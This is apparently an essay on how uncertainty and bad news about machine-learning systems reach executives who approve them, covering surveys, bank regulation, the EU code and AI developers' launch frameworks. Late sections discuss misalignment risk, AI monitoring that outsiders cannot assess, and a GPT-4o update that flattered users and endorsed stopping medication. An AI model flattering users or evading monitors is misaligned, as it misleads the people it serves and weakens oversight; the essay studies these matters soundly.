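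More careful thinking helps only if the listed risks are real. RiskRAG once listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could only read images. Rao and colleagues expect developers to correct such errors before anyone relies on the report, but an approver with no technical training probably couldn't correct them.

### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with RiskRAG, came closer to testing an approval paper. It compared a short card with a full report on an AI system's impact, using two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system. All of them could argue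 for or against the system.

| Group | Email quality, full report (1 to 5) | Email quality, card (1 to 5) | Average time, full report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Two authors rated the emails without knowing which document each writer had read, which makes the result more credible. The result suggests that a short paper can help people find and use the main arguments.

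The ratings don't measure whether people made the right recommendation. A top mark required a clear recommendation with varied arguments, so two writers who reached opposite conclusions about the same system could both score 5. A writer who said the evidence was too weak to decide might have lost marks, even if that was the best answer. One developer worried that, with such a simple card, "there may be something missing in the big picture". If the card had left out a serious risk, a well-argued email could still have scored highly.

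### What a trial on approvers would need to measure

No one appears to have published a trial of whether changing the approval paper helps executives make better decisions about machine learning systems. Bogucka and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but they leave the study of organisational leaders to future research. A trial with executives is needed because the interviews in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) suggest that some decision-makers struggle to "judge what's a really good model".

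Because a good decision can turn out badly, researchers running a trial would have to settle in advance which option the evidence supports in each case, given how much harm the organisation will accept. They could then randomly assign approvers different versions of the same risk report and let them approve, restrict, delay or reject the system. They could also ask how many severe failures the approvers expected in a year, to distinguish those who misread the report from those who understood it and still approved a dangerous system.

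The trial would also have to distinguish better judgement from general caution, so researchers would need to count rejections of safe systems as well as unsafe ones. Suppose approvers see 100 systems, of which 80 are safe enough to deploy and 20 are not. With the old paper, they reject 8 unsafe systems and 16 safe ones. With the new paper, they reject 12 and 32. The new paper stops four more unsafe launches but also blocks 16 more safe systems, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe launch does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection.

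Finding enough executives would be difficult. If a new paper raised the share of correct decisions from 60% to 75%, a trial would need about 150 approvers in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Fewer would be needed if each judged several papers. The trial should also let approvers question a tester, because *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* notes that decision-makers are used to asking for clarification, while AI tools often give a single recommendation.

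An organisation could try a smaller version with its own old approval papers, since it now knows how the approved systems performed. But executives might remember the outcomes, and nobody knows how many of the rejected systems would have been safe, because they were never used. Invented cases avoid both problems because the researchers choose the true failure rate, although executives may take more risks when no patient can be hurt.

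## Experiments, interviews and surveys on what staff pass upwards

A better approval paper helps only if staff put the bad results into it. Psychologists have tested whether people hold back bad news even when they gain nothing by it. Other researchers have asked project managers, machine learning practitioners and executives what happens at work. The experiments are well controlled, but their settings are very unlike a boardroom. The interviews and surveys depend on what people know and choose to admit.

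### Reluctance to deliver bad news

In 1970, Rosen and Tesser described the "MUM effect", short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Participants in their experiment learned of an urgent message for someone called Glen, which was either good or bad news. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that the design was meant to remove the usual reasons for silence, since the messenger had no history with Glen, no connection to the news and no obvious reward or punishment to expect. Participants were still less willing to pass on bad news than good.

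All but one participant delivered the message after Glen prompted them, according to a summary of the experiment by a student, Vaswani (2014). If the same holds at work, an approver could learn a lot by asking the testers directly which result worries them most.

Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 165 women each gave good or bad news to a close friend or a stranger. They were reluctant to give bad news to either, and the results best fitted a wish to avoid looking bad. *It’s More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. Their reluctance to give bad news was about the same across all three, and it seemed to come more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient.

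The best remedy depends on why testers withhold doubts about a model. An anonymous channel would help those who fear looking incompetent. It would do less for those who don't want to upset the approver, and the approver may have to convince them that bad news is welcome.

People can also withhold bad news from someone they never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if they had been lost. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important. This pattern appeared in every city except Madrid. If it carried over to approval papers, staff would be most likely to hold back the most important bad findings. But a tester is paid to report, and an error rate is less personal than a stranger's postcard, so these experiments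 don't show how strong the effect would be in a company.

### Status reports on software projects

Research on software projects is closer to the approver's situation, because project managers regularly report progress to executives. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study by Snow and colleagues, which found that more than 60% of status reports were biased, generally towards optimism. A typical distortion is overstating how much work is complete. The Project Management Institute's code of ethics forbids misleading or partial reports, but this written rule has not been enough to prevent them.

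Optimistic bias makes favorable reports less informative than unfavorable ones. Suppose 30 of 100 projects are in serious trouble, but the managers of 18 of those report that they are on track, while everyone else reports accurately. The executive then sees 88 projects marked "on track", about a fifth of which are in trouble, and 12 correctly marked "in trouble". Asking more questions about those 12 would not identify the 18 misreported projects.

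The executive also can't fix this by assuming every report is too optimistic, because some managers are honest and others make a project look worse than it is, which they might do to get more time or money.

*Biased project status reports* describes a survey of 91 information systems professionals who had worked on government projects. They were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large, important and subject to few controls. A machine learning system that a company considers central to its strategy would often be large and important, and perhaps subject to few controls if the company has no established way of checking such systems.

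MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* draws on 14 studies by Keil, Smith and colleagues. In this research, how selectively project managers reported depended directly on the executive's power, their trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated. Approvers therefore have some influence over how candidly staff report to them. They can't easily give up their power, but they can explain what they need to know and avoid punishing the first person who tells them.

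An executive who receives a warning may still not act on it, which Keil and colleagues call the "deaf effect". The launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a warning was ignored or never arrived. The site failed badly in October 2013, and a White House spokesman said that nobody had anticipated the size of the problems. But consultants had warned of many of them in March, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about the consultants' report in April. Some members of Congress said they were told as late as September that the project was on track. The warning seems to have reached some powerful people but not others, and it is unclear from the public record who understood it.

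A team that understates a rare, severe fault in a learned system may never be found out, whereas a manager who is too optimistic about a software project that is months behind will be found out once the deadline passes.

### What machine learning practitioners record and report

Practitioners who build products on large language models (systems that generate text, such as chatbots) often lack a result they could report with confidence. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them between February and May 2025. The interviewees included researchers, designers, engineers and marketing staff, in firms from startups to Fortune 500 companies. Many relied on "vibe checks", trying out the product and judging informally whether the answers seemed good.

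Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a sensible response to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. A chatbot's answer can be accurate and still unhelpful, and an experienced tester may notice this before anyone has designed a measure for it. But impressions like this are hard to pass on. A tester's sense that a model "gets strange with anxious patients" has no number or interval attached, so a team lead could easily cut it.

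The "results-actionability gap" of the title is a different problem, in which teams had evidence that something was wrong but couldn't turn it into an improvement, because the fault might lie in the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved or the model itself. For an approver, a three-month delay would be worthwhile if the team knew what to repair, but a team that can only say the product sometimes fails may be in the same position when the delay ends.

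Teams at Microsoft have similar difficulties, according to a study by Nahar and colleagues that Van der Maden and colleagues summarise. The study drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort, only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating their systems, and 46.5% said they chose metrics ad hoc. If a team picks its metric after seeing several candidates, the figure in the approval paper may be the most flattering one. The survey doesn't show how often that happens.

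Repeating the same test can also give different results, because many language models don't always answer the same question the same way. Suppose a team tests a model three times on the same 1,000 questions, and it gets 955, 962 and 968 right. Reporting only the best score, 96.8%, would be true but slightly misleading. The scores vary little in this case, but the approver can't know that unless the team reports all three.

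People confused goals with measures before today's language models existed. In an earlier study of text-generating systems by Zhou and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues also describe, some practitioners answered a question about quality goals by talking about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with low perplexity can still write a hospital letter that is wrong or that a patient cannot understand. Most participants were academics, and 77% evaluated systems mainly to report results in papers, so the study is weaker evidence about companies.

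Some doubts disappear because nobody writes them down. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, including engineers, data scientists and managers, about the assumptions behind their work. One scientist said the team didn't have time to check everything, so it assumed its data were correct. Such assumptions then became part of the model.

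Practitioners mostly looked for bad assumptions after a surprising result. A technical lead described building a model, finding that it performed better than expected, and only then checking for data leakage. Leakage occurs when the data contain a clue that gives away the answer but won't be available in real use. For example, the triage model's data might include the time each patient entered intensive care, which would make urgent patients easy to identify in the test but wouldn't be known when a patient arrives. If leakage raised the model's accuracy from 90% to 96%, and the team had hoped for 96%, they might not check for it.

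When practitioners did record assumptions, they often wrote flat statements like "The test data are representative" without saying what depended on them. An approver would learn more from "We assumed that next year's patients will resemble last year's. If the new clinic brings in more of the rare type, the 4% error rate no longer applies." Mothilal and colleagues also found that pressure to put numbers on assumptions could discourage people from thinking about them. A team might report that 99% of the fields in its database are complete and never discuss whether they are the right fields.

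These interviews show more about what teams fail to measure or write down than about what they tell managers. Both studies relied on volunteers' accounts of their own work, and volunteers may be more thoughtful about testing than their colleagues. Neither study followed a test result from the tester's notes to an executive. There is therefore still little direct evidence on which metrics practitioners translate for executives and which doubts they remove.

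### Which uncertainty decision-makers want to hear about

*From scientific models to decisions* (Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues, 2025), a study at Massey University in New Zealand, used interviews to compare 17 scientists who model floods, earthquakes and other hazards with 15 people who make decisions about emergencies in central and local government.

The scientists mostly talked about where uncertainty comes from, such as gaps in the data and choices in the model, and described it with probability distributions. The decision-makers wanted to know what the uncertainty meant for their plans. One said that a number for it would not have been especially useful, but it would help to know what the model was based on, for instance whether it used old elevation data when a better survey existed. The same person remembered being told that a flood model left out sea walls. Another wanted to know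 why the scientists had picked one model out of three.

These questions carry over easily to a learned system:

| What a decision-maker might ask about a flood model | The same question about the triage model |
|---|---|
| Does it use the latest survey of the land? | How old are the patient records? |
| Does it include the sea walls? | Does it work on dictated notes? |
| Why this model and not the other two? | How many models did the team try, and why did it choose this one? |
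| What would the uncertainty change in our plans? | How many extra nurses should be on duty? |

The first three questions are about distribution shift and the strength of the evidence, not sampling error. A technical team that only adds an interval to "96% accurate" may therefore leave out what the executive most wanted to know.

However, the decision-makers wanted different things. One recalled asking a scientist for a plain figure: "I really need you to tell me 40%, 80%". Another complained that after two earthquakes in 2011, scientists spoke of a 40% chance or a once-in-40-years event, which meant nothing to that person. The two phrases are easy to confuse. A once-in-40-years event has a chance of about 2.5% in any one year, while "a 40% chance" means little without a stated period. The complaint may therefore have been about an unclear number more than about numbers in general.

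Some scientists left uncertainty out deliberately. One said that their models' uncertainties were too complex to explain fully even to other scientists, so they would not try with a decision-maker. The scientist also worried that people who heard about uncertainty would stop believing anything. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, vague statements of uncertainty reduced trust more than numerical ranges did, so a long list of doubts that doesn't say how large each one is might well have the effect the scientist feared.

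The decision-makers also did not want every detail. One thought it wrong to ask for detail outside their own expertise and preferred to rely on experts to explain the implications. Both scientists and decision-makers favoured scenarios, such as a best and a worst case, and thought that working together beforehand made uncertainty easier to discuss. At the hospital, the approver could meet the testers before the tests begin and agree with them on which failures would stop the launch.

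Dhungana and colleagues recruited participants through referrals, and they interviewed the decision-makers in 2021 and the scientists in 2022. The two groups were not discussing the same report, so the study can't show that a particular scientist withheld something a particular official needed. Emergency managers also have to act quickly, which may explain some of their impatience with distributions, whereas an executive approving a model usually has time to ask for another meeting.

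What people want may also differ from what they would understand. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that showed planners a forecast with an uncertainty band around it. Only five of 44 interview excerpts about how it communicated uncertainty were positive. Some participants confused the band with the forecast, and one asked what the difference was. A team that heard this reaction might remove the band, although a sentence explaining it might have solved the problem.

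### Surveys of executives and staff

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, but many of their sponsors sell advice, audits or software for managing AI risk, and so have a commercial reason to publish worrying results.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in March and April 2025. About one in five chief executives thought they had AI risk under control, compared with a third of other top executives, as Euronews (2025) reported. If caveats disappeared on the way up, we would expect the chief executives to be more confident than the executives below them.

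Chief executives' caution doesn't show that warnings reach them intact. They may be cautious because they know they see only summaries, or because they would have to answer for a failure. Their colleagues may also know more about the controls and have good reason to be confident. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to survey people in the same company about the same system and then check who was right.

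ISACA, an association for IT auditors and related professions, polled more than 3,400 staff in these fields. According to Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026), 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 43% were highly confident that it could explain a serious incident to regulators. In early 2026, the accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, and 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Explaining an incident and passing an audit are different tasks, so these results do not show that staff are more confident than leaders.

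The headline in Intelligibberish also shows how a finding can change in a single retelling. An executive who is 90% sure of passing an audit lacks full confidence, but probably would not fail it. A finding from a poll of 500 US technology leaders changed in a similar way. EY (2026) announced in March that 85% of them put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive AI vetting", but CIO Dive reported that they put it ahead of AI governance. The original answer is much less alarming, because no test of a learned system is ever complete and many careful people would decline to test one exhaustively.

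In the same poll, 52% of AI projects at department level had no formal approval or oversight. Quinn reports in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* that only half of firms let the people in charge of ethics and governance stop an unsafe project. If the 52% figure is roughly right, the approver's main problem with many systems is that they have no approval paper. But leaders may not know how many projects their departments run without permission, so some were probably guessing.

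Approvers also report pressure to say yes. According to Intelligibberish, the security company Trend Micro surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers, and 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" and said they were overridden to keep up with competitors. However, people who approved a system that later caused trouble have a motive to remember the pressure as stronger than it was.

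Firms that do apply their rules complain that this holds up projects. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). A single project was enough to count towards that figure, and reviews that find problems will probably slow some projects.

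### The 47% who knew of a bypass

EY (2026) published another US survey on 15 September, of senior AI executives. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the sample as 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, and describes the bypassing as happening "at some point to meet a deployment deadline".

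If those 202 people were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 40% to 54%. The wording creates more doubt than the sample size, because "at some point" would count a company that skipped one form in three years the same as one that skips testing every month. "Bypassed" could mean that a team launched without telling the approver, who therefore never heard about the risk. It could also mean that the approver waived the review, and may have understood the risk and gone ahead anyway.

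The true share could also be higher, because respondents could report only what they knew about and were willing to admit, and a team that avoids a review has good reason to keep quiet about it. Neely adds that 98% of the respondents' organisations had a formal AI governance policy, but that 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in their systems.

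The same survey contains some evidence that reviews work. Of the organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, and the companies that commissioned them may have picked systems they already doubted. The survey also doesn't show how serious the problems were or whether the changed decisions turned out better.

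A company can find out how often its own staff bypass approval without a survey, by listing every machine learning system in use and comparing each launch date with the date on the approval document. A missing document, or one dated after the launch, would be harder to explain away than an answer to a questionnaire.

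## Documents and rules that govern what approvers see

Staff who want to be candid must still use their organisation's forms and follow its rules. Outsiders rarely see approval papers, but they can read many of the documents that inform them, including model cards, bank regulators' guidance and AI developers' safety policies.

### Model cards with copied risks

A hospital that downloads a model or buys one built on a public model may learn about its weaknesses mainly from the model card. Rao and colleagues, who developed RiskRAG, counted how many model cards on Hugging Face discussed risks in July 2024.

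| What they counted | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 765,973 | |
| Models with a card | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
| Different risk sections, after removing copies | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Of the cards that had a section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or a similar subject, 96% had the same text as another card.

Some cards have a suitable heading but no usable risk beneath it. When Rao and colleagues extracted individual risks from the 267 most downloaded cards in their final set, they dropped about a fifth for this reason, leaving 215. Their search could also have missed cards that describe a weakness under another heading, such as "evaluation".

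Copying is sometimes reasonable because many models are modified versions of an older one and share its faults. Rao and colleagues give the example of a small language model with gender and race biases similar to those of its parent. But a copied section can't describe what the modification changed. If the triage model were a public language model retrained on patient notes, the parent's card might warn about gender bias but not about dictated notes or the rare type of patient.

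The 0.6% figure also overstates the problem for most buyers, because the site hosts many experiments that no company will deploy. An earlier count of 32,000 cards, which Rao and colleagues cite, found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards and in 39% of the 100 most downloaded. The 39% figure is more relevant to a hospital choosing a well-known model, but it still means that most popular models lacked such a section. Both counts are from 2024 or earlier, and practice may have changed since.

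### What US bank regulators wanted in 2011

Filling in a Hugging Face model card properly is voluntary, but banks have regulators. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models that is often called SR 11-7. Most of its 21 pages concern how to build and check a model, but a few passages cover how to communicate the results to decision-makers.

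The regulators wanted reports to be clear and to recognise that modellers and decision-makers "often come from quite different backgrounds" and may read the same report differently. They recommended showing a range of estimates under different assumptions. They also mentioned confidence intervals and suggested giving a range instead of a single figure to "avoid spurious precision".

A confidence interval, such as the 2.9% to 5.4% around the triage model's error rate, covers sampling error. Estimates under different assumptions can cover distribution shift. For example, the error rate would be 3.7% with no patients of the rare type and 5.6% if they made up 30% of the total. A paper that included both ranges would give the approver most of the information that "96% accurate" leaves out.

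The regulators also addressed some of the vague words that staff use to reassure. A bank that called a model's outputs "conservative" was supposed to define and measure the conservatism and tell the model's users about it. The regulators warned that picking an extreme value from a model's forecasts may not be cautious if the forecasts themselves are wrong.

### What survived in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The table compares the passages that affect what an approver sees.

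| 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Reports for decision-makers should be clear and allow for different backgrounds | No equivalent |
| Ranges can signal a model's uncertainty better than a single figure | No equivalent |
| Good validation reports have an executive summary with the main limitations and assumptions | "Adequate documentation", with no mention of a summary |
| If staff can't validate a model before use, reports to senior management should say so | Staff inform "relevant stakeholders" of the model's limitations |
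| Senior management reports regularly to the board on significant model risk | Clear roles and responsibilities, with no mention of a board |
| If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid the model's use or tightly restrict it | Validation clarifies appropriate use and whether corrective action may be needed |
| Effective challenge | Kept |

The new guidance does not mention a bank's directors or senior management. It uses the word "uncertainty" once, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose. A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully and still give its executives a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty.

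The most important change in wording may be from "senior management" to "relevant stakeholders". Suppose a bank urgently needs a fraud model and launches it before validation is complete. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should have told its executives, but under the 2026 guidance it could reasonably count the fraud team as the relevant stakeholders and tell nobody else.

The 2026 version keeps effective challenge but changes the emphasis. In 2011 the regulators said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. They wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also warned that business managers are less likely to question a model when its results favour them. The 2026 version omits the advice on pay and the warning about managers.

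Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, concludes that the regulators now put less weight on independent validation. The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change than it appears, because the 2011 guidance also said that independence was "not an end in itself" and that regulators should judge it by actions and outcomes. The regulators mainly removed the detail on how to achieve independence.

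### The argument over flexibility

The case for the new guidance is that examiners and banks had come to treat the old guidance as a checklist. Orrick reports complaints that they applied it more prescriptively than intended, especially at small community banks. The regulators now expect their guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden", and FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* says that a bank's practices should fit its size, complexity and risks.

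Focusing review on the most material models could improve safety as well as save money. For example, a hypothetical bank with 400 models spends 40 hours a year reviewing each, or 16,000 hours in total. If it instead spent 300 hours on each of the 20 models that could do the most damage, it would still have about 26 hours for each of the others, and the approver would know far more about the models that matter. But the bank gains nothing if it puts a dangerous model in the wrong group, and under the new guidance the bank itself judges which models are material.

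Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, told the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that regulators often judged banks' use of AI under guidance written before generative AI existed. He said this caused "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate.

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because both are changing quickly, and left banks to rely on their general risk management. This removes an outdated rule but doesn't tell banks what to do. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves.

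Tom Fox and Matt Kelly make a similar complaint about the guidance as a whole in Compliance Podcast Network's *Banking Regulators Cut Model Risk Guidance*. They argue that thin principles have replaced detailed expectations and that management now decides what is material and how much oversight it needs. They contrast 109 pages of old OCC guidance with 12 pages of new text. The 2011 guidance had only 21 pages, so the 109 pages are presumably the OCC's handbook for examiners, which the OCC withdrew at the same time.

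The regulators also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. That power is probably more useful against a bank whose models are causing serious trouble than against one whose board papers are too vague. The promise not to criticise may also weaken the bank's risk staff, who could once say that the regulator expected a page on limitations in the board paper and now have to argue for it without that support.

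After the banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance, state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to do the opposite, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. That request concerned supervision in general, not SR 26-2 in particular.

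The arguments for flexibility are good against annual reviews of trivial models and against holding small banks to large banks' standards, but weak against the passages on reporting. Adding a range and a list of main limitations to a paper takes little time once the validators have done the work, and the 2011 guidance only recommended it. But there is no public evidence of how many banks followed that advice, so dropping it may have changed less in practice than the table suggests.

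### The OCC's framework for newer AI

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework, which calls AI "Super Intelligence" following an executive order, applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC advises classifying a use by its possible consequences and by how much people hand over to the system, not by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

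Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's parts on reporting, under which the board and senior management "may" receive information on important uses of AI. Internal reports may cover the executives accountable for each use, significant changes, incidents, exceptions to controls and assurance results. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, a distinction that a headline accuracy figure hides.

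Directors and senior managers, who were missing from the April guidance, are therefore included again, at least for the newest systems. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the summary's list of what internal reports might contain includes neither ranges nor the strength of the evidence. A board could receive a complete register of AI systems, each with an owner and an incident count, and still not know how well the systems had been tested.

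### Management duties in the EU code

The European Union has been more specific about who in a company must do what. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

Signatories have to divide responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four jobs:

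- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives own the risks and manage them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person can't also run research or product development.
- Internal or external auditors give the overseeing body assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

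A company can adapt this division to its own structure, but the division offers some protection against the problems that economists' models of reporting predict. The monitoring executive has less to gain from a launch than the head of the product does, and the auditors give the board a source of information other than the executives being audited.

The code also covers whether staff speak up. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and one suggested sign of success is an anonymous survey in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. The survey could miss people who distrust its anonymity, but a board would still learn more from it than from a written ban on misleading reports.

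Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report covers the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead. This information would be useful in an approval paper, but the code requires it for the regulator. A company could send the AI Office a careful report and give its chief executive a brief summary. The chapter also does not apply to a hospital that deploys a triage model.

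### Who advises and who decides at three AI developers

OpenAI's framework describes two documents that staff prepare for the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive. The first describes what the model can do. The second explains how severe harm could occur, which safeguards apply, how well they work, what risk remains and any notable limits of the information.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, committees make the decision. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability triggers a response plan, which bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve. If the model reaches that level, general release must wait until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company said it would extend these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside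 Google.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Subject experts and internal reviewers | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate committee |
| What the decision-maker receives | The group's recommendation | The risk report and the internal criticism of it | The response plan or safety case |
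| Role of the board | Can reverse the decision | Usually informed afterwards | Not specified for individual launches |

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement protects best against uncertainty absorption. Its two decision-makers receive the objections along with the argument for the conclusion, so they can see where the experts disagreed. A recommendation from OpenAI's group could leave out a minority view, although the chief executive can presumably ask for the full reports. A safety case should give the evidence for each claim, but its argument may look adequate while leaving out objections that its writers considered and dismissed.

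The arrangements look weaker as a check on commercial pressure. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who accepts the risk also runs the business, which loses revenue if a launch slips. A committee spreads that pressure over several people, but it may leave no one person accountable for a bad decision, and outsiders can't tell from the framework who sat on the committee for a given launch. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so its column in the table may soon be out of date.

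### "Low risk" on different grounds

The conclusion of even a full report can mean less than it appears to. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of that judgement on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

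METR agreed mostly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

An approver who sees only the words "low risk", endorsed by an outside reviewer, would not know how soon that conclusion could become outdated. The invented figures below show two models with the same overall risk.

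| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that it would try, if able | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it | 50% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Overall risk if a later version is certainly able | 10% | 0.4% |

Model A is safe because it is weak, so an upgrade could make it 50 times as dangerous. Model B is safe mainly because it is unlikely to try, so the same upgrade would only double its risk. The real difference could be larger, because a more capable model may also be better at getting round safeguards, and the table assumes the chance of that stays the same. No one can measure these probabilities well, and METR did not express its reasoning this way. But it would be a serious mistake to approve the next version of Model A because the last one was rated "low".

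The same problem can arise at the hospital. Suppose no patient with a life-threatening condition goes home by mistake during the triage model's first year. The model may never have made that error, or it may have made it 12 times and a nurse caught every case. The annual report would show zero severe failures either way. If an executive then removed the nurse's check to save money, the hospital would be no worse off in the first case but could expect about 12 severe failures a year in the second. The paper should therefore state what the low rating depends on, much as companies should state under the EU code when their justification would stop holding.

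### What the public documents can't show

During its review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested, so anyone who read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold such material, since a description of what monitors miss could help someone evade them.

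Internal papers may be more candid than public ones because competitors and journalists won't read them, but they may also be much shorter. An outsider can learn from a framework that the chief executive receives a risk report, but not whether they read it, how long the meeting lasted, or whether someone reduced 100 pages to a message saying "no blockers". Bank supervision is no more open, because examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential.

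Public documents are better evidence of the rules than of whether anyone followed them. A board may by custom receive a report that the framework does not require, or may receive a required report too late for it to matter. Courts and accident investigators sometimes obtain the papers a board received, but usually after something has gone wrong, so few papers from successful launches are available for comparison.

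## Reports on AI developers' launch decisions

Outsiders learn about specific launches mainly from what a company admits after a failure and from journalists who talk to its staff. A good case report can establish who knew about a problem, when they learned of it, and what they did next.

Reports on launch decisions can't show how often executives ignore warnings, because journalists and investigators pick cases that went wrong, and outsiders almost never learn how many warnings came before launches that went well. Suppose testers say that 40 of a company's 100 updates feel wrong, and 5 of the 100 cause trouble, including 4 that the testers flagged. Someone who studied only the failures would find that testers had warned about 80% of them. But 36 of the 40 flagged updates went well, so an executive who stopped every flagged update would have blocked nine good ones for each bad one.

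Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a failure, people can see which remark mattered and can forget the others that the executive heard that week. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a number of former employees were not surprised, and that five people said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Those concerns may well have been justified, but a general worry about security would fit almost any later breach, and people who did not expect a breach are unlikely to tell a reporter so.

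Executives and staff also have reasons to slant their accounts of a warning, so admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. OpenAI made several such admissions about a launch in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. The April update made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users reported that it praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

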